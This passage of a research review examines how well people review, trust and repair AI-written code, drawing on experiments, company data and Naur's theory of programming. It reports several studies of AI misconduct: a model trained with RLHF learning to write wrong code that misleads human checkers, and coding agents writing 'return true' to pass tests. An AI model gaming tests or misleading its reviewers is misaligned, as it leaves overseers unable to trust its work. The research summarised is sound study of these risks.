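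These figures aren't directly comparable with the 49% for assertions. Someone who reads a program has to find an unknown number of faults anywhere in it, while the programmers in the assertion experiment answered a yes-or-no question about a line or two, which they could have got right half the time by guessing. The high miss rates show that people are unreliable at finding errors in code. Until somebody gives the same reviewers human-written and AI-written code of similar difficulty, we won't know whether they are worse at it when an AI wrote the code.

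Reviewers tend to find a larger share of the defects when a change is small, so agents that submit large changes are a concern. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several attempts to help reviewers find more defects. In one, 11 practitioners and students found more bugs in less time with a tool that analysed which other parts of the program a change would affect. In another, 183 students completed 915 reviews, and turning the task into a game made no difference to the quality of the reviews.

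An AI-written review is another possible aid. In the main experiment of *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without one. Those who had an AI review concentrated on the places it pointed out. They found more minor problems than the others, but did not find more of the serious ones. The AI review partly determined where the developers looked, so the two checks were not independent, which limits how much the human check can add.

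Even if reviewers are no worse at finding errors in AI-generated code than in human-written code, the whole process may still catch fewer. A human author usually has to understand a program to some extent before changing it, and that understanding catches errors before review begins. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to think about it. A 50% catch rate in review was more acceptable when the author had already caught some of the errors.

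### Do people know when they have missed something?

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were about as confident in their wrong judgments as in their correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, their confidence averaged about 4 in both cases, whether the assertion they were judging was right or wrong. Having someone else check the answers they felt least sure about would therefore have caught few extra errors.

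A common measure of overconfidence is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right.

A rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, but suppose for illustration that every programmer had claimed to be 80% sure of every answer. The gap would then depend on how many of the assertions were wrong:

| Assertions judged | Stated confidence | Answers that are right | Gap |
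|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| All wrong | 80% | 49% | 31 points |
| Half of them wrong | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| One in ten wrong | 80% | 71% | 9 points |

The programmers are equally good in every row. In the last row they seem only slightly overconfident overall, because most of the assertions are right and the programmers recognise most of those. But they are still 31 points too confident about the faulty ones. A company that compared confidence with accuracy across all its reviews could easily miss this overconfidence, so it should calculate the gap separately for changes that later proved faulty.

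On average, AI-written explanations did not make people more accurate. Kaufman and Murali showed some assertions with a plain-English comment describing what the assertion checked. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment, although this difference may be due to chance. Their confidence nevertheless rose from 3.99 to 4.25, a statistically significant increase. In schemes like Monperrus's, where people read a summary instead of the code, an incomplete summary can likewise make readers feel that they understand a change better than they do.

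Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the gap between how well people predicted whole programs would work and how well they did. The 72 participants had all taken a course in writing software requirements. Each wrote a short Python program with ChatGPT-4o's help. The program either suggested free meeting times or checked whether there were enough resources to meet a set of requests. Participants each wrote at least five tests, confirmed that their program passed them, and then predicted how well it would do on 33 hidden tests.

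One group started work immediately, and another first filled in a simple template with the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. These participants overestimated their programs' correctness by about 23 percentage points, or between seven and eight of the 33 tests. Their own tests had all passed, which probably made them more confident, but people tend to test the situations they have already thought of.

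Part of the overestimate comes from the task. The description of the meeting program leaves "typical working hours" undefined, and the researchers based some hidden tests on rules they considered plausible, so a participant could fail a test by making a different but reasonable assumption. Working programmers face the same problem when a client has unwritten rules, and well-calibrated participants would have lowered their predictions to allow for it.

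A third group had to write a much fuller specification, including what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual inputs and how it should choose between equally good answers. Their programs failed 47% fewer hidden tests than those of the group that wrote no specification, while the simple template reduced failures by only 9%. They also judged their programs more cautiously, even though the programs were better. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that explicit requirements make the expected behaviour visible. Listing the ways a program could go wrong gives people specific things to check, and may also make them suspect that there are others they haven't listed.

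The fuller specification didn't help in every respect. The researchers later added a rule, such as no meetings starting after 3 p.m. on Fridays, and asked participants to update their programs. In the group with the fullest specifications, more programs lost something that had previously worked, although each of these programs lost less.

### Security flaws

Security flaws are hard for reviewers to catch because an insecure program can do everything its user asked for. The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people five programming tasks, such as opening a file only if it was inside a permitted folder. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 could not.

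In four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure programs more often than those without it. They were also more likely to believe that their programs were secure. But only 15% of participants were professionals, and the comparison group had only 14 people. An earlier experiment, which used a weaker model and only the C programming language, was inconclusive, and Perry and colleagues got mixed results on their one task in C. The effect on security therefore seems to vary with the task, and the results are weak evidence about the security of code from current models.

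A later experiment by Serafini and colleagues helps to explain how people let such flaws through. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure advice, and developers often trusted it, including a recommendation to use MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data that attackers can break. Developers used less of the insecure code when the researchers gave them security guidelines, which suggests that at least some of them could recognise the problem once they were looking for it.

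Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, saw a similar lapse among 15 professional engineers. They interviewed the engineers about security and then watched them do a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first request, including those who had just described the relevant risks. Bappy and colleagues conclude that engineers who use AI think about security when they review the code instead of when they write it. By then they are often short of time, and they consider security less consistently.

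The engineers also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code that projects reuse, although mistakes in security-critical code can do far more damage. Some had invented their own precautions, such as asking the AI at the end whether any security problems remained. With only 15 participants, the study is too small to establish how common any of this is, but it shows that someone can know about a type of flaw and still not look for it.

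Experience didn't reliably help either. Bappy and colleagues found that engineers who learned their trade before AI tools existed did not consistently do better on security than those who had always used them. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience made people better at judging assertions. Edmundson and colleagues reported earlier that more experienced developers were not necessarily better at finding vulnerabilities in human-written code.

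Everyone in these experiments was new to the code, so the results do not show that expertise is useless. Vendetect's author, by contrast, had written the function that Claude wrongly blamed for the crash. Such familiarity with a program may matter more than years in the profession, but experiments with unfamiliar code cannot measure that advantage.

### Are AI errors harder to see?

The software researcher Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that errors in AI-generated code are harder to notice than human errors. People's mistakes have many causes, including slips, overload and misunderstood requirements, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a good chance of noticing them. But a language model produces code by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation, so its code looks plausible even when it is wrong. Spinellis adds that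 people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms and tend to trust automated systems too much. Programmers who don't understand the code they are writing soon find out, because they can't make it work, whereas a reviewer can approve a change that has passed its tests without realizing that they don't understand it.

The results on confidence fit the last part of this argument well. Programmers who misjudged an assertion felt as confident as those who judged it correctly, and incomplete explanations made them even more confident. There is less support for the idea that reviewers trust code more because it comes from an AI. The labels made no measurable difference in the two large experiments, and practitioners say they trust AI-written changes less. Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, but the results on experience don't support this.

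None of the label experiments tests the central claim, that AI errors look more plausible than human ones. Butler et al. and Khojah et al. changed only what people believed about who wrote the code. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment contained real AI errors, and people missed half of them, but the experiment included no human-written assertions for comparison. Human errors can look plausible too, since programmers rarely submit code that looks wrong to them.

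Training a model on human feedback can make its errors harder for people to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check programs that a model wrote before and after this training. The training did not make the model better at the programming problems, but the share of wrong programs that people accepted as right rose by about 18 percentage points. The wrong programs written after training were more likely to pass the evaluators' simple tests and were harder to read.

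If people can't see an error, they may reward the answer that contains it, and training then produces more such answers. This explains plausible errors better than the fact that the model chooses likely continuations, which it did both before and after the training. However, the evaluators had only a few minutes for each program, and developers now also train coding models on problems where automatic tests determine the reward. This training doesn't reward code just for pleasing a person, but it can reward code that passes the tests without solving the problem, as StrongDM found when its agents wrote "return true".

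The errors that remain can also be harder to see simply because automatic checks have removed the easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of changes contains 70 obvious faults and 30 subtle ones, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the obvious faults and 30% of the subtle ones. The reviewer finds 65 of the 100. If an agent runs the tests before submitting its work and corrects 60 of the obvious faults, the reviewer catches 8 obvious faults and 9 subtle ones, or 17 of the remaining 40.

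The reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 65% to about 43%, although the reviewer is as good as before and the AI's code is no more convincing. The number of missed faults has also fallen, from 35 to 23. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that AI errors are unusually deceptive or that reviewers have become careless. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in most of the changes they read will still have trouble telling whether the changes are good or the remaining faults are too subtle for them.

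To test Spinellis's claim directly, researchers would have to collect real errors made by people and by current models, then match human and AI errors of the same type in code that is similar in size and complexity and passes the same tests. Reviewers would then judge the code without knowing who wrote it and say how sure they were. If they missed more of the AI errors under these conditions, the code itself would have to be the reason.

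## Does human review hold up when AI produces most of the code?

In the experiments described so far, researchers handed each participant a piece of code and waited for a verdict. At work, a reviewer may skip a change, approve it without reading it, or have dozens of others waiting. The share of faults that people catch in review (*c*) therefore depends on two things:

*c* = *r* × *d*

Here *r* is the share of faulty changes that a person examines, and *d* is the share of faults that people catch in the changes they examine. Experiments estimate *d*. Records from working teams are better evidence about *r* than about *d*, since they show who reviewed a change but rarely whether it was faulty.

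### How many AI-written changes does a person review?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

The low overall review rate has more to do with the project than with who wrote the code, because some projects review very little code of any kind. In the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Only 29% of the agents' pull requests in these projects had no recorded review, compared with about 74% in the remaining projects. The true review rate may also be higher than reported, because Duma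 and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if someone read and approved it without leaving a comment.

People comment differently on agents' work. In the projects with both kinds of pull request, about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written changes. A project's records can therefore show that a person took part in a review when the person only gave an agent its next task.

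*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives more recent figures, covering 224 organisations with AI projects up to June 2026. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

The number of comments per thousand lines of code fell much further. By June 2026 it had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for the others. Reviewers were commenting less on both groups, so growing trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. However, only 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end, and the others probably included some unmarked AI-written code.

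Review also seems to depend on who submits the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, developers who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project. A careful project would probably do the opposite, because people who rarely work on a piece of code are less likely to notice what an agent has broken in it.

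Code review conversations that a human reviewer started were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects.

Longer conversations don't necessarily mean closer checking. In one example, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. When people reviewed human-written code, 48% of conversations led to a related change in the merged code without any further exchange with an AI. For agents' code the figure was 17.5%, and two-thirds of the conversations continued with the agent. Zhong and colleagues studied only conversations, so their data don't measure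 how many changes nobody discussed.

Rejections are also a poor measure of caught errors. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reflected a clear failure by the agent. A project can reject correct code, for example because someone else has already fixed the problem.

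### What happened when one company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

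The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The changes were also bigger, with the median rising from 35 to 61 lines. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
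| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not review less in total. The company had about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the earlier shares apply to early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

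The fall in human review from 89% to 68% would reduce the share of faults that people catch from about 45% to 34% if reviewers catch half of the faults in the changes they review, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers did with wrong assertions, and if faulty changes are as likely to be reviewed as sound ones. This also assumes that reviewers who approve a change without comment have read it properly. If only the reviewers who commented had done so, the share would fall from about 20% to 11%.

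Even so, quality didn't visibly collapse. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end than at the beginning. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. If people had been the main safeguard against bad code, less human review should have led to more reverts and urgent fixes.

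This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures could fail to detect a slower decline. Reverts and rollbacks reflect only the errors that someone has noticed, and an error that appears only in rare conditions may take longer than two weeks to show up. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and problems with maintainability.

The researchers also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes might repair faults in new AI-written code, or agents might have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs. They also found 1.4 times as many reverts per developer. Reverts had become a smaller share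 of the work, but the total number of faults affecting users may still have grown.

Reviewers at the company don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The company's label may not reliably show how its developers used AI, but the result fits the fall in comments across the 224 organisations, since in both cases review became thinner as the amount of code grew, whoever had written it.

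The company relied on AI reviewers to fill the gap. They may have caught many of the faults that people no longer looked for, which would help explain the steady revert rate. But an AI reviewer adds less protection if it misses the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found that in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, the same agent had written and reviewed it.

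The company is a single, unusually favourable case. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, and most of the gains came in newer parts of its code. A company with older code might get a smaller increase in output and less pressure on its reviewers, but it might also have more trouble with the changes it did make, because old code contains more unwritten rules.

### Do reviewers become more lenient with practice?

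People who repeatedly see an agent's work turn out well may stop examining it closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Habituation at the Gate*, which studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub. The 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025, so they concern older agents than today's. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

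The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. The rates are low because reviewers can also request changes or just comment. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues also give a larger figure of 14.5 percentage points. They pooled everyone's reviews, sorted them by the reviewer's experience at the time, and split them into tenths. Approval was 27.9% in the least experienced tenth and 42.4% in the most experienced.

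This is largely the same change measured between its two extremes. The first five groups average about 29% and the last five about 37%, close to the comparison of halves. The rise of 6.7 points is a better measure of how much individual reviewers changed, because it uses all of each person's reviews. Counting every reviewer equally gives a rise of 6.1 points.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines. The average fell by 22% between the first and last tenth, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yet the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, probably because requests waited in a longer queue.

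Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely. Comments fell, which suggests to them that reviewers were reading less.

But a comment records a problem that the reviewer has raised, not how closely the reviewer has read. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and also find less to comment on. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of their code. An invented example shows how much this matters. Each row describes 1,000 pull requests:

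| | Faulty | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Overall approval | Faults approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 40% | 15% | 30% | 60 |
| Better agents, equally careful reviewers | 130 | 40% | 15% | 37% | about 20 |
| Same agents, less careful reviewers | 400 | 40% | 32% | 37% | 128 |

The approval rate rises by about seven percentage points in both cases, but reviewers let through a third as many faults as before in one and more than twice as many in the other. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether more or fewer faults are getting through.

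To narrow down the explanations, Yu and colleagues compared approval rates for agents' pull requests and human-written ones in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' pull requests and 38% of the human ones. By June, the agents' approval rate was about 10 points higher than the human one, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The change is consistent with reviewers getting used to agents, but also with the agents getting better.

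A second check gives more support to habituation. When the researchers modelled each reviewer's decisions, the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did. Updates to an agent reach everyone on the same date, so if better code were the only cause, the date should have been the better predictor. But a reviewer's experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two influences are hard to separate.

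The results also vary by agent. Approval of GitHub Copilot's work rose by 9.1 points, the only increase clearly above zero. Approval rose by 3.8 points for Devin and 1.8 for Codex and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but chance could explain all three changes. Few people had repeatedly reviewed work by Codex or Cursor, so the study might have missed a real effect for those two. It provides good evidence that reviewers became more approving, at least of Copilot, but only suggestive evidence that they became careless.

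### What reviewers say they do

Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If a doubt remained, more than twice as many said they would block an AI-written change as would block a human-written one. Only 5.5% said they would approve an AI-written change and note the doubt, compared with about 20% for a human-written change.

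Reviewers also want different evidence before they approve AI-written code. For human-written changes, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written changes, the most common reason was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through all the critical cases (55%, compared with 29% for human-written changes). About a fifth said they rewrite some of an AI's more difficult logic to check it, twice as many as do this for a colleague's code.

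Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report that practitioners are willing to review an AI-written change if its scope is limited, somebody has validated it, and a particular person will maintain it after the merge. Some projects have turned such expectations into rules. The paper cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who examined 1,000 of the most popular GitHub projects and found AI policies in 118. About three-quarters of these policies require human involvement, but a person can be involved in a change without reading it closely.

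Reasoning through every critical case takes time, which is hard to reconcile with a company where people comment on only a fifth of pull requests. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they typically do but did not observe them, so the answers may describe how people think they ought to review. Those who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests reported a slightly smaller difference in trust between AI and human authors, as one would expect if people get used to agents. But the link was weak, and it was not significant when the researchers compared groups with different amounts of experience.

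Even if the survey answers are honest, blocking every doubtful change could offer little protection, because reviewers have to notice a reason for doubt first. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so blocking the changes they doubted would have stopped few of their mistakes. A reviewer following that rule could approve the $72 checkout without hesitation.

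Workload explains more of the gap. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company how often they fall short of their own standards. The researchers interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026, although not everyone answered every question. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

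About 35% of respondents said they review less thoroughly than they want to at least half the time. 47% said this happens more often since AI began helping to write the code, and 19% said less often. More than half said keeping up with reviews had become harder. Reviewers can therefore have high standards for AI-written code, as the first survey suggests, but know that their reviews don't meet them.

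Only 9% of the people invited took part in Newman and colleagues' survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. On balance, though, respondents said that the same kinds of mistake recur less often than before and that authors are less likely to ignore their comments.

Several changes add to reviewers' work. About 60% of reviewers receive overly large pull requests more often than before, while 13% receive them less often. Almost half more often deal with authors who can't explain their own changes. One interviewee used to check reliable colleagues' work less rigorously, but now has to treat every change as if an intern had written it. Reviewers used to rely on a colleague's track record to decide where they could save effort, but it is a poorer guide when they don't know how much of the code the colleague has read.

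Another interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have disrupted the way almost everyone views their e-mail. The team realised this only after merging it. Such a change can pass its tests and look correct to anyone who considers only the original problem. To catch it, a reviewer needs to know how the rest of the product works and have time to think about the consequences.

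AI review tools have not solved the workload problem. Developers who used them generally said the tools improved the quality and speed of their reviews. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than developers who didn't use them, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI.

The tools may still change what people look for. About 71% of developers said their reviews now focus more on things like design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This could make people more useful as a fallback, since automatic checks are least able to find errors such as a wrong specification. Some interviewees had moved to this kind of review because they trusted an AI to catch smaller faults, while another had lost the patience to read code line by line.

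## Can workers repair software they did not write?

When a faulty change gets past review, someone has to repair it, often in code they have never read. Programmers have long repaired code written by former colleagues and outside suppliers. But if an agent wrote the code and reviewers only skimmed it, there may never have been anyone who understood it well enough to explain it.

### From complaint to repair

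Suppose a customer complains to the online shop that her coat "cost too much". The programmer who deals with the complaint usually works through five steps, and each takes longer for someone who doesn't know the program's design:

1. Reproduce the fault, which means making it happen again on purpose. The programmer buys a $100 coat in a test copy of the shop and pays $80, the correct sale price. Someone who doesn't know that customers can combine a voucher with a sale may conclude that nothing is wrong.
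2. Narrow down its location. A programmer who knows the code opens the file that calculates discounts. A newcomer has to follow the price through the basket, the checkout and the payment page.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cause and test it. If the checkout takes the voucher off first, the coat should cost $63 in a 30% sale instead of $60. A newcomer may confirm this and still not know whether the shop wanted it that way.
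4. Change the code. Several changes would give the right price, and a newcomer can't easily tell which of them suits the rest of the program.
5. Check that nothing else has broken. A newcomer may not know that the refund page relies on the old calculation, and the test suite may not cover refunds.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) quote a student who got stuck while fixing a bug in an unfamiliar recipe website. The student eventually realised that the call that fetched data added new results to the old ones instead of replacing them, so the program also had to clear the old ones. The student had been using GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, but neither helped with this.

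### Naur's view of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

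A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the real world and why it is written that way. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how the new requirement resembles what the program already does. Naur thought nobody could write all of this down, because people recognise such resemblances much as they recognise faces or tunes, without rules they could list.

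He supported this with two cases. In one, a group of programmers extended another group's compiler, using the full code, extensive documentation and the original group's advice. Several times they proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, although the documentation discussed these at length. The original group noticed immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

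The other case concerns a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, starting during its design. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated code. Programmers at individual installations had documentation and guidance from the producer, but regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

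In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. People notice only when they want a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Naur thought nobody could recover the theory from documentation alone. He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch, which he expected to take no more work than reviving it.

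By this definition, an agent-written program that nobody has studied is dead on the day of its release. An agent might have the theory instead. Naur believed that only people could, but agents can show the abilities he described to some extent. Claude explained and fixed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, though it also gave a plausible but wrong explanation of the crash in Vendetect. Even an agent that explained programs reliably would not fully replace people's own understanding, because the fallback is needed when the agent has failed.

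Naur's two cases show that good documentation may not be enough, even for capable and motivated programmers. But the cases came from his own experience or from people he knew, and they don't prove that recovering a theory from the code is impossible.

A more recent term for the missing understanding is cognitive debt. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder, whereas cognitive debt builds up when people put off understanding their work. Borg and colleagues take the term from an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed less brain activity and remembered less about their work. The experiment is only indirect evidence about programming, but distinguishing the two kinds of debt is useful because a program can be tidy and well tested even when nobody knows why it works.

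### Professionals already maintain strangers' code

An obvious reply to Naur is that programmers routinely repair and extend code whose authors have left. Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI assistance is harder for others to work with, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java website for finding recipes. Those using AI assistants produced 39 working solutions, and those working without them produced 37.

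In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. They had to let users search for recipes by cost. The results were as follows:

| | First developer used AI | First developer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in second phase | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code that tests run | 70% | 70% |
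| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The quality score is CodeHealth, which falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to understand. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company that created the measure.

This is evidence against a large penalty for AI-assisted code, but there could still be a smaller one. The researchers wanted 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They estimate that the second developer needed about 13% less time when the first was a habitual AI user, but the plausible range runs from 46% less to 33% more.

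Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. Many of the others probably never started, as in the first phase, but the comparison also leaves out anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing.

The developers who finished extended a stranger's program within a few hours, which supports the reply to Naur. But they were adding a feature, not looking for the cause of an unexplained fault. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when nobody has understood the code, because in both groups a person had written or directed the first solution. That person was unavailable to the next developer in both groups, so the comparison shows whether AI assistance makes code harder to work with, not the effect of losing the people who understand it, which is Naur's concern.

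The experiment also took place in late 2024, and no participant handed the whole task to an agent. A few came close and produced far more code than anyone working without AI. Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody in the other group added more than 660. The largest solution added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a library. It scored well for quality, but a developer taking it over would still have to work out which parts matter.

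Maintaining a stranger's code is also easier when somebody can answer questions about it. The second group in Naur's compiler case succeeded partly because it could ask the first group questions. A company with one poorly understood program can assign its best people to it, but if agents write most of the company's software, it may have dozens of such programs.

### Repairing Copilot's mistakes

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that tested repair directly. In it, 28 people from a university community, at least 24 of them students, worked on three small Java programs. An early version of Copilot had written parts of the programs, which contained 12 known bugs. The researchers had chosen the requests to Copilot because they produced errors. Participants had 20 minutes for each program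 and could use Copilot to help with the repairs.

Half of the participants learned before starting that Copilot had written the code. They fixed 58% of the bugs, while the others fixed 45%. Even the better group left about four in ten bugs unfixed in programs the size of student exercises, although the time limit may have been partly responsible.

Participants would not have expected a person to make some of the mistakes. In one program, the code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers. In another, Copilot had copied the answers to the example problems into the code instead of calculating them, and one participant thought the copied numbers must have some special meaning. Looking for the author's reason is often a sensible way to understand an odd line of human-written code, but it can waste time with AI-written code because the line may be there for no good reason.

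Most participants said they used their usual methods, such as reading the code to understand its purpose, following it step by step, and running it to see what happened. On average, they ran a program about 7.5 times per task and used a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a program, about 2.4 times. But some found the generated code so tangled that they deleted it and wrote their own. One participant noted that they could not ask Copilot how it had arrived at its code, as they could with a human programmer.

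Participants who knew the code's origin reported more effort. They also seemed to search the code more and use Copilot more often, although chance could explain those two differences. Tang and colleagues conclude that these participants paid more attention to the code comments containing the requests given to Copilot, but the reported ratio of time spent on code to time spent on comments suggests the opposite.

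Of the 14 participants who were not told that an AI had written the code, 11 didn't realise it. Knowing this may have helped the others look for the right kinds of mistakes. But the difference in repair success was barely statistically significant in a small study with many comparisons, and AI labels made no measurable difference in the two large review experiments. The study is therefore weak evidence that labelling AI-written code would improve repairs today.

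### Four ways out

People don't always have to repair faulty software by hand. They can also ask the AI to try again, have it regenerate the faulty part, or return to the last version that worked:

| Way out | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair by hand | Someone knows the code, or the fault is in a small, separate part | A newcomer is slow and may add a patch that doesn't fit the design |
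| Ask the AI again | A test reproduces the fault, and other tests cover the rest of the program | The AI changes more than it needs to or adds new faults |
| Regenerate the part | The part is small and has an exact specification | The new version lacks unwritten rules and earlier corrections |
| Return to the last working version | The fault arrived with a recent change | Newer data or later changes depend on the faulty version |

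If a service has just gone down after an update, returning to the previous version is usually the best first step, because it restores the service before anyone has found the cause. This won't help if the fault has been there from the start. For example, if the shop's checkout has always taken the voucher off first, no earlier version has the right price.

Asking the AI again is often the easiest option. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers tested how precisely models make repairs. They had AI models plant bugs in working programs, so they knew which lines needed to change, and then asked models to fix the programs with as few edits as possible. They used two main measures besides the usual tests:

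precision = necessary edits ÷ all edits

recall = bugs fixed ÷ bugs planted

Suppose a program has two bugs, each needing a one-line change. A model that fixes both but changes 20 lines has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The benchmark's scoring is slightly more lenient, because it allows for correct repairs that need a little more than the smallest change.

On 484 programs with bugs that could span several lines, GPT-5.5's repairs passed all the tests in 84% of cases, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.7. But only 61% of GPT-5.5's edits were necessary, compared with 78% of Claude's. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both measures, at 85% and 78%. Just 37% of the older GPT-5.1-Codex's edits were necessary, so models have become more precise as well as better at passing tests.

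These averages imply that a repair needing ten changed lines would grow to about 13 lines at a precision of 78%, 16 at 61% and 27 at 37%. For the better models, the extra reading is modest. A few of the unnecessary edits in the benchmark even fixed real bugs that the researchers had not known about. But every edit to working code can introduce a fault, and it leaves people's knowledge of the program slightly more out of date.

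In a separate experiment, giving older models up to three more attempts raised the share of programs that passed the tests, but precision stayed the same or fell in most cases. Even Claude Code, which could see the tests and error messages, had a precision of only about 50%. Precision dropped substantially when the researchers left out the instruction to change as little as possible.

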